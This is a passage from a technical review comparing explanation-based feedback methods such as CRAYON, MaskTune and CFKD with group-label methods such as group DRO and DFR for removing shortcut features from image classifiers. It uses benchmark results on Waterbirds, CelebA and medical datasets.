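- RR-ClArC had these choices as well as the form of its penalty and a strength between 0.1 and 10 million.
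- CFKD mostly used settings from earlier work, because a full search would have taken too much computation.

A larger search can find a better model, but it can also find one that fits a small validation set by chance. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of attempts or the same computing time, and show how much the results depend on that limit.

Such details can change a result considerably. On one version of the breast-cancer images, Bender and colleagues report an average group accuracy of 71.9% for DFR, while Delzer and Bender report 63.2%. Both papers report 55.3% for the uncorrected model and 78.7% for CFKD, so CFKD's lead over DFR was 6.8 points in the first paper and 15.5 in the second. On the smiling faces, DFR scored lower in the first paper (53.0%) than in the second (57.5%).

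## Accuracy when every group is well represented

In the standard benchmarks, even the smallest group has dozens or thousands of training examples. Group methods work well here, and the ability of explanation feedback to compensate for missing groups offers little advantage. Explanation feedback is therefore worth collecting only if it produces a more accurate model than group methods do from the same examples.

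### CRAYON and its 12 rivals

The largest trial of explanation feedback is the one in which Lee and colleagues tested CRAYON, with yes-no answers from 5,893 people recruited online. Besides Waterbirds, they used two datasets:

- **Biased CelebA** has 20,200 photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise a smile. The shortcut is hair colour. In 10,000 photographs the person has black hair and smiles, and in 10,000 the person has blond hair and does not. Each of the two minority groups has 100 photographs.
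- **Backgrounds Challenge** has 45,405 training photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs and wheeled vehicles. The backgrounds are too varied to sort into groups, so the main test shuffles them among all the images and measures overall accuracy.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the first two datasets and accuracy with shuffled backgrounds on the third. Every network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

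| Method | Annotation | Waterbirds | Biased CelebA | Backgrounds Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | None | 28.4% | 32.6% | 78.3% |
| Longer ordinary training | None | 22.5% | 37.8% | 77.9% |
| JTT | None | 46.9% | 35.3% | 77.6% |
| MaskTune | None | 45.7% | 37.7% | 78.1% |
| LC | None | 61.7% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Gradient penalty | Masks | 54.0% | 42.2% | 80.1% |
| ActDiff | Masks | 64.6% | 41.3% | 75.8% |
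| Bounding boxes | Boxes | 66.4% | 33.3% | 80.8% |
| CRAYON, neurons | Yes-no | 69.0% | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| CRAYON, saliency maps | Yes-no | 72.3% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| CRAYON, both | Yes-no | 76.0% | 84.4% | 81.7% |

LC corrects a network's class scores using a second, deliberately biased network. ActDiff trains the network to represent an image the same way whether or not a mask hides the background. Of the 12 competing methods, seven used no human annotation and five used masks or boxes. None trained on group labels or refitted the last layer on balanced data.

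Lee and colleagues chose CRAYON's settings by its performance on the training data. For the competing methods, they searched around the values in the original papers and kept the best settings. CRAYON's saliency-map version gave stable results over a wide range of settings, but doubling or halving one loss weight could noticeably change the combined version's results.

CRAYON came first on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, it beat bounding boxes by almost ten points in the worst group but by only 0.2 points on average across groups. On Biased CelebA, it beat the mask methods by more than 40 points, but poor masks may explain much of that gap. The dataset has no hand-drawn masks, so Lee and colleagues made substitutes by marking where the eyes and mouth usually are. The boxes around these areas also covered the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls.

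JTT scored 46.9% on Waterbirds, compared with its published 86.7%. Correct-n-Contrast, a related method that also starts from a first network's errors, scored 47.0% here, whereas Qiao and colleagues list it at 88.5%. Lee and colleagues took the errors from the uncorrected network after it had finished training. They note that it misclassified few training images on Biased CelebA and only 2% on Backgrounds Challenge, which left these methods little to upweight. The original JTT avoids this by stopping the first run early, at a point chosen with group-labelled validation images. The trial is therefore good evidence that yes-no answers can compete with masks, but weak evidence of how they compare with a well-tuned group method.

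CRAYON's best version also took more human work than group labels would have. On Waterbirds, the saliency maps took twice as many judgements as labelling every background once, and people also judged 2,060 image patches for the neurons.

### Hiding what the model relied on

MaskTune, one of CRAYON's rivals, uses explanations but asks nobody whether they are right. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, describe a short procedure:

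1. Train a network fully in the ordinary way.
2. Compute a heatmap for each training image, showing which areas contributed most to the predicted class.
3. Blank out the areas whose heatmap values are more than two standard deviations above that image's mean.
4. Train the network on the blanked images for one more epoch, at a low learning rate.

If the network used the lake to recognise a waterbird, step 3 hides part of the lake, so the network has to find something else that predicts the class. A longer or faster second run made the network forget useful features it had already learned.

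If the network was relying on the bird, the procedure hides the bird, so it depends, like JTT, on the network learning the shortcut first. The choice of area does matter. On handwritten digits with a blue square as the shortcut, MaskTune did much better than a version that blanked out random areas. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that MaskTune can't hide a shortcut that slightly changes every pixel, such as the colour cast of a particular camera, because there is no single area to blank out.

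On CelebA, where the class is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, MaskTune reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% without using group labels, even to choose a model. Ordinary training scored 47.2%, and the best other method that used no group labels at all scored 55.0%. MaskTune closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, which usually scores 88.9%.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first cleaned the Waterbirds data. Some background photographs already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They removed these images and corrected species that had the wrong class label. On the cleaned data, worst-group accuracy was 80.8% for ordinary training, 86.4% for MaskTune and 89.3% for group DRO. The MaskTune and group DRO scores are close, given standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.1 points.

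Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues credit the cleaning with raising ordinary training from 60% to 80.8%, but the 60% comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who used different training settings. Idrissi and colleagues had already reached 85.5% on the original data by tuning ordinary training, and group DRO scored no higher on the cleaned data than its published 91.4%. Some of the 20-point rise therefore probably comes from the training settings. Whatever the cause, an uncorrected network in one paper can score higher than a corrected network in another.

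### Scores from different papers

The next table shows the extent of this problem. It lists the worst-group accuracies of ResNet-50s on Waterbirds with 95% correlation.

| Method | Source | Data | Annotation | Ordinary training | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAYON, both | Lee and colleagues | Standard | Yes-no answers | 28.4% | 76.0% |
| GALS | Petryk and colleagues | Standard | A phrase naming the object | 73.1% | 76.5% |
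| MaskTune | Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Cleaned | None | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Group DRO | Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | Cleaned | Group labels, training and validation | 80.8% | 89.3% |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | Standard | Group labels, training and validation | 60.0% (standard settings) | 91.4% |

MaskTune's final score is ten points higher than CRAYON's, but CRAYON improved on its baseline by 48 points and MaskTune by fewer than six. Neither comparison is reliable by itself, because a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement and a strong one raises the final score. In the one trial that included both methods, CRAYON scored 30 points higher.

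CRAYON and GALS, the method that turns a phrase into a soft mask, end with almost the same accuracy, although they started 45 points apart. Both finish about 15 points below group DRO, and below the 85.5% of well-tuned ordinary training. That tuning used group labels in the validation set, while CRAYON did not. Petryk and colleagues found that GALS increased from 60% to 69% the share of test images in which the point most important to the network lay on the bird, but it raised worst-group accuracy by only 3.5 points.

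CelebA has even fewer comparable results. CRAYON's 84.4% can't be compared directly with group DRO's 88.9%, because the first figure is for recognising smiles and the second for recognising blond hair, with different shortcuts and different numbers of minority images. MaskTune's 78.0% is for blond hair, but MaskTune uses no human feedback. The closest match with human feedback is Clarify, where users' phrases define the groups for a method much like group DRO.

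Group DRO's results also vary. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024), it scored only 63.6% on Waterbirds and 59.4% on CelebA with a ResNet-34, a smaller network. Its overall accuracy on CelebA was 95.0%, about what ordinary training usually achieves, which suggests that the regularisation was too weak for group DRO to have much effect. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) compares group DRO with a method that edits a trained ResNet-34, and reports that ten cleaned samples were enough to reduce the network's reliance on the background substantially. Beating group DRO on this network could be much easier than beating 91.4%.

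Scores also depend on which labels are used to choose a model. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) says that methods without group labels commonly choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. The paper's own method lost significant accuracy on CelebA when models were chosen this way rather than by worst-group accuracy, and lost less on Waterbirds. Blond men are a small part of the blond class, so a model can do well on the class and badly on them. Methods such as MaskTune have this disadvantage, but group DRO does not. For methods with group labels in both training and validation, the same paper describes choosing models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, which would make their scores too high.

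Copied scores can also mislead. Garg and colleagues list scores for ExMap, which clusters heatmaps to infer the groups, and GEORGE, which clusters activations, but took them from papers that corrected the network in different ways. ExMap is listed at 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, and GEORGE at 76.2% and 53.7%, which leaves gaps of about 16 and 31 points. When Chakraborty and colleagues used last-layer retraining (DFR) with both sets of groups, heatmaps were ahead by only 0.8 and 1.1 points.

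### Both families in one set-up

Group labels do better than penalties on explanations in the comparisons that hold the network and data fixed. In the study that introduced SupER, GALS scored 12 points below group DRO and 14 below DFR on standard Waterbirds. SupER came closer but still scored below both. When Darbinyan and colleagues cleaned up the features of a frozen network, masks did 11 points worse than group labels.

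A likely reason is that group labels and worst-group accuracy refer to the same groups. DFR and group DRO directly raise accuracy on waterbirds on land. A penalty on the background raises it only if the background was causing the network's errors on those images, and only to the extent that the penalty removes the background's influence. The penalty also doesn't correct the shortage of waterbirds in the training set, and this class imbalance accounts for much of the error in the worst group.

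Explanations do better when they are used to infer groups or create new images. In Roder and Schweighofer's trial, pasting birds onto random backgrounds beat DFR by about two points. Garg and colleagues ran ExMap and DFR themselves on two datasets, with the same tuning budget. On one, a set of handwritten digits with too few eights, worst-group accuracy was 96.7% for ExMap, 97.1% for DFR and 93.9% for ordinary training. Inferred groups therefore worked almost as well there as labelled ones, even without group labels in the validation set.

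The other dataset was ISIC, the skin photographs in which only benign lesions have coloured patches. On images without patches, ExMap ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% for both DFR and ordinary training. With a pretrained ResNet-50, neither kind of annotation helped much.

That result casts doubt on an apparent win for explanation feedback on ISIC. In the trial by Heo and colleagues, the best mask method beat group DRO by nine points in worst-group accuracy. They used a small network without pretraining, and their measure, unlike the ranking, depends on how readily a model predicts "malignant". They also chose the learning rate and weight decay that suited ordinary training and kept these values for most other methods, though they retuned weight decay for the gradient penalty. Group DRO often needs much stronger regularisation than ordinary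 training, so it could probably have scored higher. Another mask method, which adds random noise to the masked pixels, scored 55.2%, about three points below group DRO.

Delzer and Bender compared explanation feedback with group labels in 2026, using the same networks and data, but most of their minority groups had only ten images. No trial appears to have compared CRAYON or a mask penalty with well-tuned group DRO and DFR on both Waterbirds and CelebA. On the existing evidence, feedback that only changes a model's explanations trails group labels when every group is well represented, by roughly 10 points on Waterbirds. Feedback that people or programs convert into groups or new training images can match group labels, and occasionally does slightly better.

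### Text

No study seems to compare explanation feedback with group labels on text when every group is well represented. Qiao and colleagues compare many group methods on MultiNLI and CivilComments, but no explanation method. CRAYON and GALS were built for images, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues leave text to future work.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports the nearest result. Its method automatically identifies concepts that a classifier wrongly associates with a class and penalises the classifier for using them. On CivilComments, this raised worst-group accuracy to 31.3%, compared with 18.7% for group DRO and 19.1% for a penalty on randomly chosen irrelevant concepts. The gap between the two penalties suggests that identifying the right concepts mattered. However, the training data contained no examples that contradicted the shortcut, so group DRO had no such examples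 to upweight.

In MultiNLI, a negation word such as "never" is sometimes what makes one sentence contradict another, so a mask penalty that marked such words as irrelevant everywhere would remove part of the core feature. Group labels leave the words in place and only stop the classifier from benefiting when it relies on them too much.

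## Accuracy when minority examples are very few

Group methods learn what a minority group looks like from its images, and medical datasets often contain only a handful of such images. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under these conditions. Most of their minority groups had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. The methods were last-layer retraining (DFR), group DRO, the two concept-vector methods P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the activations, RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction, and CFKD adds edited images that a teacher has judged.

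### Five datasets in nine versions

The datasets are the same ones on which Delzer and Bender tested heatmap clusters: Squares (where the shortcut is the brightness of the background), smiling faces (a watermark), blond hair (gender), cancer tissue (the colour cast) and Follicles (size). Every dataset except Follicles comes in two versions, with these training images:

| Version | Class A, no shortcut | Class A, shortcut | Class B, no shortcut | Class B, shortcut |
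|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minority groups | 392 | 8 | 8 | 392 |
| One minority group | 200 | 200 | 392 | 8 |

The validation sets have the same proportions and a quarter as many images. Follicles keeps its natural imbalance, with 1,205 training images, 93 of them in the smallest group.

For each version, Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, from random starting weights, then applied all five corrections to that same network. Seven of the nine networks had fitted every training image, including the minority images, but did badly on new ones. On Squares with two minority groups, the network's accuracy averaged 51.1% across groups and was 1.8% in the worst group, almost exactly what a classifier that uses only the background would score.

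### Results with true group labels

The first table gives average group accuracy on the test images. Every method except CFKD used true group labels. Bold marks the best score in each row.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | **94.5%** |
| Squares, one | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | **92.4%** | 91.5% |
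| Smiling, two | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | **79.6%** |
| Smiling, one | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | **86.6%** |
| Blond, two | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | **79.1%** |
| Blond, one | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | **87.2%** |
| Cancer tissue, two | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | **81.3%** | 78.7% |
| Cancer tissue, one | 75.4% | **81.8%** | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
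| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | **83.9%** |
| Mean | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases, RR-ClArC in two and DFR in one. On average, CFKD gained 19 points over the uncorrected network, RR-ClArC 14, P-ClArC 11, group DRO 7 and DFR 4. On the standard benchmarks, by contrast, group methods usually do better than penalties on explanations.

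Worst-group accuracy gives a less one-sided picture:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | **88.3%** |
| Squares, one | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 63.0% | **81.0%** | 78.0% |
| Smiling, two | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | **51.2%** |
| Smiling, one | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | **84.4%** |
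| Blond, two | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | **55.8%** | 52.1% |
| Blond, one | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | **67.9%** |
| Cancer tissue, two | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | **68.7%** | 45.9% |
| Cancer tissue, one | 42.1% | 60.5% | **75.6%** | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | **70.8%** | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Mean | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

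By this measure, CFKD led in four cases, RR-ClArC in three, and group DRO and DFR in one each. CFKD's average lead over RR-ClArC shrank from five points to three, and group DRO caught up with P-ClArC.

The choice of measure matters most for blond hair. Delzer and Bender conclude that only CFKD substantially improved the network there. This is true of average group accuracy, but RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy by 18 and 26 points, about as much as CFKD did. Gender is a complicated shortcut that combines cues such as hairstyle, beard, make-up and chin shape, but one direction in the activations evidently captured enough of it to help the rarest group.

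The tissue images with one minority group are the clearest exception to CFKD's success. CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, while all three methods that use group labels without a gradient penalty raised average group accuracy by about six points. Some of CFKD's edited images showed altered cells and others a changed colour cast, as they should, and Delzer and Bender could not find what had gone wrong by looking through them.

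DFR's four-point lead in the worst group on Follicles is uncertain. The test set is a tenth of the data, or about 150 images, and the rarest group makes up 7.8% of the dataset. If the split was roughly proportional, that group has about a dozen test images, so the lead could depend on how a single follicle was classified.

### Why the group methods gained so little

With eight images from each group, DFR had only 32 images. The starting network usually classified all 32 correctly before the refit, with a loss close to zero, so the refit had almost nothing to correct. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before the refit.

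The other results broadly fit this explanation. The networks for Follicles and for smiles with two minority groups were the only ones that had not memorised their training images. DFR gained an average of 8.2 points on these two datasets and 3.0 points on the other seven.

On Squares with two minority groups, CFKD reached 94.5% and DFR 52.1%, although both retrained only the last layer in this trial. The features in that layer were therefore good enough to recover the core feature, as Kirichenko and colleagues would predict, but DFR lacked a varied set of minority images that the network had not already memorised. These results count against Delzer and Bender's other suggestion, that DFR is limited because it changes only the last layer. They suggest that in simple images such as Squares, the brightness of the square and that of the background may be easier to separate in an earlier layer.

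Group DRO can change every layer and uses all 800 training images, but only eight of them come from each minority group. It often needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand. On Squares with two minority groups, it learned to classify about half of the minority test images correctly, but it became less confident and made some new errors on the majority groups. RR-ClArC corrected more of the minority images without either problem.

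A concept vector can be fairly accurate with eight minority images if the shortcut is simple, because it only has to capture the average difference that the shortcut makes. In the versions with one minority group, the vector need not rely on minority images, because class A has 200 images with the shortcut and 200 without. If a shortage of minority images were the main problem for concept vectors, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC should both do better in these versions. RR-ClArC did close a larger share of the gap to perfect accuracy on three of the four datasets, but P-ClArC closed a smaller share on all four.

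### Choosing settings with two validation images

Every method also needs validation images to choose its settings or decide when to stop. With two images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In the versions with two minority groups, one minority image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points, as much as 49 majority images do together. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 50%, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is 35 points with two images, compared with about four points with the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set.

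Searching over many settings makes this worse. A model that is right about half of minority images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. P-ClArC had up to 156 combinations of settings. If all of them were this poor and their errors were independent, about ten would still get all four right. A much better model, with a true accuracy of 80% on minority images, would do so only 41% of the time. Real combinations start from the same network and share many errors, but the search can still easily select a lucky model over a good one.

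Delzer and Bender found several examples of this:

- The uncorrected network for tissue with two minority groups averaged 75.0% across groups on the validation images and 55.3% on the test images.
- On blond hair with one minority group, P-ClArC worked best on the test images when they placed its edit after layer 6, but the validation images favoured layer 1.
- On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6%. Computing the concept vector in the other way, with all other settings unchanged, would have given 81.1%.
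- On Squares with two minority groups, three versions of RR-ClArC tied for the best validation score, so the 79.6% in the table is the average of their test scores.

Chance also affected group DRO, although there were few settings to choose from. In the smile task with two minority groups, its worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with the much less accurate labels from heatmap clusters.

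An alternative is to choose settings by overall accuracy, which counts every validation image equally. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning to predict well for many groups at once, supports this for small samples and recommends tuning by total loss. In its simulations, choosing settings by the worst group's loss improved that loss with 26,000 training points but became unreliable with 260.

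Overall accuracy is a biased measure when the validation images contain the shortcut, because it can favour a classifier that relies only on the shortcut. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) describes this problem for a ResNet-34 trained on Waterbirds. To generalise, the network has to stop using the shortcut, which lowers its validation accuracy, so choosing by average accuracy tends to reject the better models. Accuracy on the minority images avoids this bias but is noisy when there are few of them.

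A moderate number of minority images may be enough to avoid this. JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues used smaller validation sets. The smallest set that preserved its accuracy would contain about 13 waterbirds on land.

CFKD avoids the problem in another way, by using feedback accuracy, the share of edited images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. Bender and other colleagues introduced both CFKD and this measure in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Delzer and Bender made four edits of each validation image, so they could base the measure on up to 800 verdicts, regardless of the original images' groups. They used it only to decide how long to retrain, up to 20 passes through the data. CFKD therefore had a steadier measure and fewer chances to select a model that scored well by luck, but the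 measure depends on a teacher who can do the task without relying on the shortcut.

### How much the comparison favours CFKD

The trial disadvantaged the group methods, because DFR had to reuse training images and group DRO had to correct an already trained network. Holding out half of the minority images would have left four or five for the starting network and the same number for DFR. That might still have helped, since even a few unseen images would have given DFR some errors to correct.

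Starting from random weights probably hurt the group methods as well. On Waterbirds, much of DFR's success comes from features that the network learned on ImageNet, which a ResNet-18 trained on only 800 images lacks. This is a fair test of what the methods can do without pretraining, but few people with 800 images would now train a network from scratch.

Bender worked on both the method and the test, and Delzer had already worked with him on the CFKD paper of October 2025. Five of the nine cases appear in both comparisons, and the scores for CFKD, group DRO and P-ClArC are exactly the same in all five. These scores probably come from the same runs, so the study does not independently confirm them. The four versions with one minority group are new, and the methods rank in the same order there, with average gains of 15 points for CFKD, 12 for RR-ClArC, 8 for P-ClArC, 5 for group DRO and 3 for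 DFR.

DFR's scores, by contrast, changed in four of the five shared cases, although the number of images and the strength of the shortcut are apparently the same:

| Dataset | DFR, October 2025 | DFR, April 2026 | CFKD, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minority groups | 52.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, two | 53.0% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Blond, two | 77.5% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Cancer tissue, two | 71.9% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
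| Follicles | 73.3% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

The largest difference is 9.4 points, on Follicles, where CFKD's lead over DFR falls from 10.6 points to 1.2. The uncorrected network's score on Follicles also differs (65.9% in the first paper and 72.5% in the second), although the final scores of the other four methods are the same. DFR's mean over the five datasets hardly changes (65.6% and 65.7%), so the DFR runs in the second paper were not simply better or worse overall. More likely, DFR's result with so few images depends heavily on details such as which images it uses.

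Differences of a few points in this trial therefore mean little. CFKD's leads of 20 to 40 points over DFR on Squares and Smiling are too large to explain this way, and so is RR-ClArC's lead on most versions of those datasets. The results for blond hair, tissue and follicles are closer. Delzer and Bender ask readers to treat the scores as practical trends, not a definitive ranking. The trial did not include masks or yes-no answers.

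### More images and stronger shortcuts

In their October 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues varied the conditions using Squares and Smiling. They measure a shortcut's strength by its correlation with the class. In their main comparison the correlation is 0.96, which means that the shortcut matches the class in 98% of images. At a correlation of zero, it matches in half of them.

One set of tests kept the correlation at 0.96 while increasing the number of images. Each minority group stayed at 1% of the data, so 1,000 images include ten from the group and 10,000 would include 100. CFKD did well with 1,000 images and improved with more. DFR and RR-ClArC failed with few images and never caught up with CFKD. The gap did narrow as the number of minority images increased, which fits the group methods' much better results on the standard benchmarks.

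In the other set of experiments, Delzer and Bender kept the number of images at 1,000 and varied the correlation. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell sharply for the uncorrected network, DFR and RR-ClArC. CFKD's accuracy hardly changed on Squares and fell only moderately on Smiling. CFKD still worked at a correlation of 1, where the minority groups are empty and neither DFR nor RR-ClArC can run. They trained the image generator on the same skewed images as the classifier, so CFKD does not need a generator trained on a balanced dataset. The generator has to combine features from its training images in new ways, and the teacher supplies the correct labels.

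The result depends on a good generator. Bender and colleagues replaced SCE, their own, with three older ones and measured average group accuracy again:

| Generator | Squares | Smiling | Cancer tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 51.1% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| SCE | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |
| FastDiME | 88.1% | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| DiME | 51.1% | 62.1% | 48.4% |
| ACE | 51.1% | 79.4% | 55.3% |

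Only SCE helped on the tissue images, and two of the others made the classifier worse. CFKD's lead over group labels may not carry over to a new kind of image, especially if nobody can tell by eye whether the edits are realistic.

### Starting from a pretrained model

CFKD's lead also shrank when the classifier started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained for general use. Bender and colleagues tested this on the tissue images with UNI, a foundation model for pathology. They either trained all of UNI further or kept it fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features. The figures are average group accuracies.

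| Starting point | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD | CFKD's lead over DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from random weights | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% | 6.8 points |
| UNI, trained further | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 2.3 points |
| UNI, kept fixed | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% | 1.6 points |

CFKD's lead of about two points is well within the variation in DFR's scores, so this test gives no firm reason to prefer CFKD for a foundation model. Before any correction, UNI reduced the harm from the shortcut but did not remove it. After CFKD, the small network scored higher than either version of UNI. This result is surprising enough that the test needs to be repeated on other data.

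Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, report a different result with a new way of making the edits. SCE needs many small steps for each edit, but the new method, DiDAE, needs only one:

1. Pass the image through a frozen foundation model, such as CLIP, to get a vector.
2. Choose a direction for one concept, such as gender or hair colour.
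3. Move the vector along that direction to the highest or lowest value found in the validation images.
4. Turn the new vector back into an image with a diffusion model, which also receives a code for details such as pose and texture so that these stay the same.

This cuts much of the time CFKD takes. SCE produced about 0.02 images per second on one graphics processor, so the 4,000 edits for a dataset of 1,000 images would take more than two days. DiDAE produced 14 per second on CelebA and would finish in about five minutes. The teacher can also judge a whole direction at once instead of each image. This worked as well as judging each image on Squares, but reduced the benefit by about a third on blond hair.

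The paper measures success by the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that a correction closes:

gain = (corrected accuracy − uncorrected accuracy) / (100% − uncorrected accuracy)

Both accuracies are averages across groups. The next table compares DiDAE with the earlier methods on Squares and on a task from the NICO++ dataset. The NICO++ task is to tell crocodiles from lizards when the surroundings are the shortcut.

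| Method | Squares | Crocodile or lizard |
|---|---|---|
| CFKD with DiDAE | 80.1% | 16.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 56.2% | 10.7% |
| P-ClArC | 56.2% | −5.0% |
| Group DRO | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| DFR | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The claim by Bender, Kunz and colleagues that CFKD achieves this without group labels is true only in a narrow sense on Squares. They used the known brightness of the square and the background both to train the model that turns images into vectors and to fit the directions. DiDAE therefore had more detailed information about the shortcut than a group label contains. The animal task is a cleaner test because the directions came from a public collection that nobody had fitted to the shortcut. There, accuracy rose only from 57% to 64%, and the final figure was about two and a half points higher than with RR-ClArC.

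The paper also repeats its main tests with up to four random starts, whereas the earlier comparisons did not report repeated runs. On Squares, CFKD closed 90.6% of the gap when it used SCE and 77.0% when it used DiDAE, with standard deviations of one or two points. On tissue images with a correlation of 1, which leaves both minority groups empty, CFKD with DiDAE closed 35.0% of the gap, with a standard deviation of ten points. With the older generator DiME, CFKD closed 69.1% of the gap on Squares, although DiME had given no improvement there in 2025. CFKD's large gain on Squares seems dependable, but a single run can give a very misleading estimate of how well a particular generator works.

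With a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features, CFKD closed 70.6% of the gap on blond hair, compared with 32.7% for a separate ResNet-18. This differs from the small gains on UNI, probably because DiDAE edits in the same space that the classifier uses. Bender, Kunz and colleagues did not run DFR or group DRO on these features, but they did try removing the gender direction and retraining the classifier, which closed only 22.6% of the gap. They attribute this to foundation models storing a concept such as gender in several overlapping directions. Removing one direction leaves the others in place, whereas edited images train the classifier to ignore gender in all of them.
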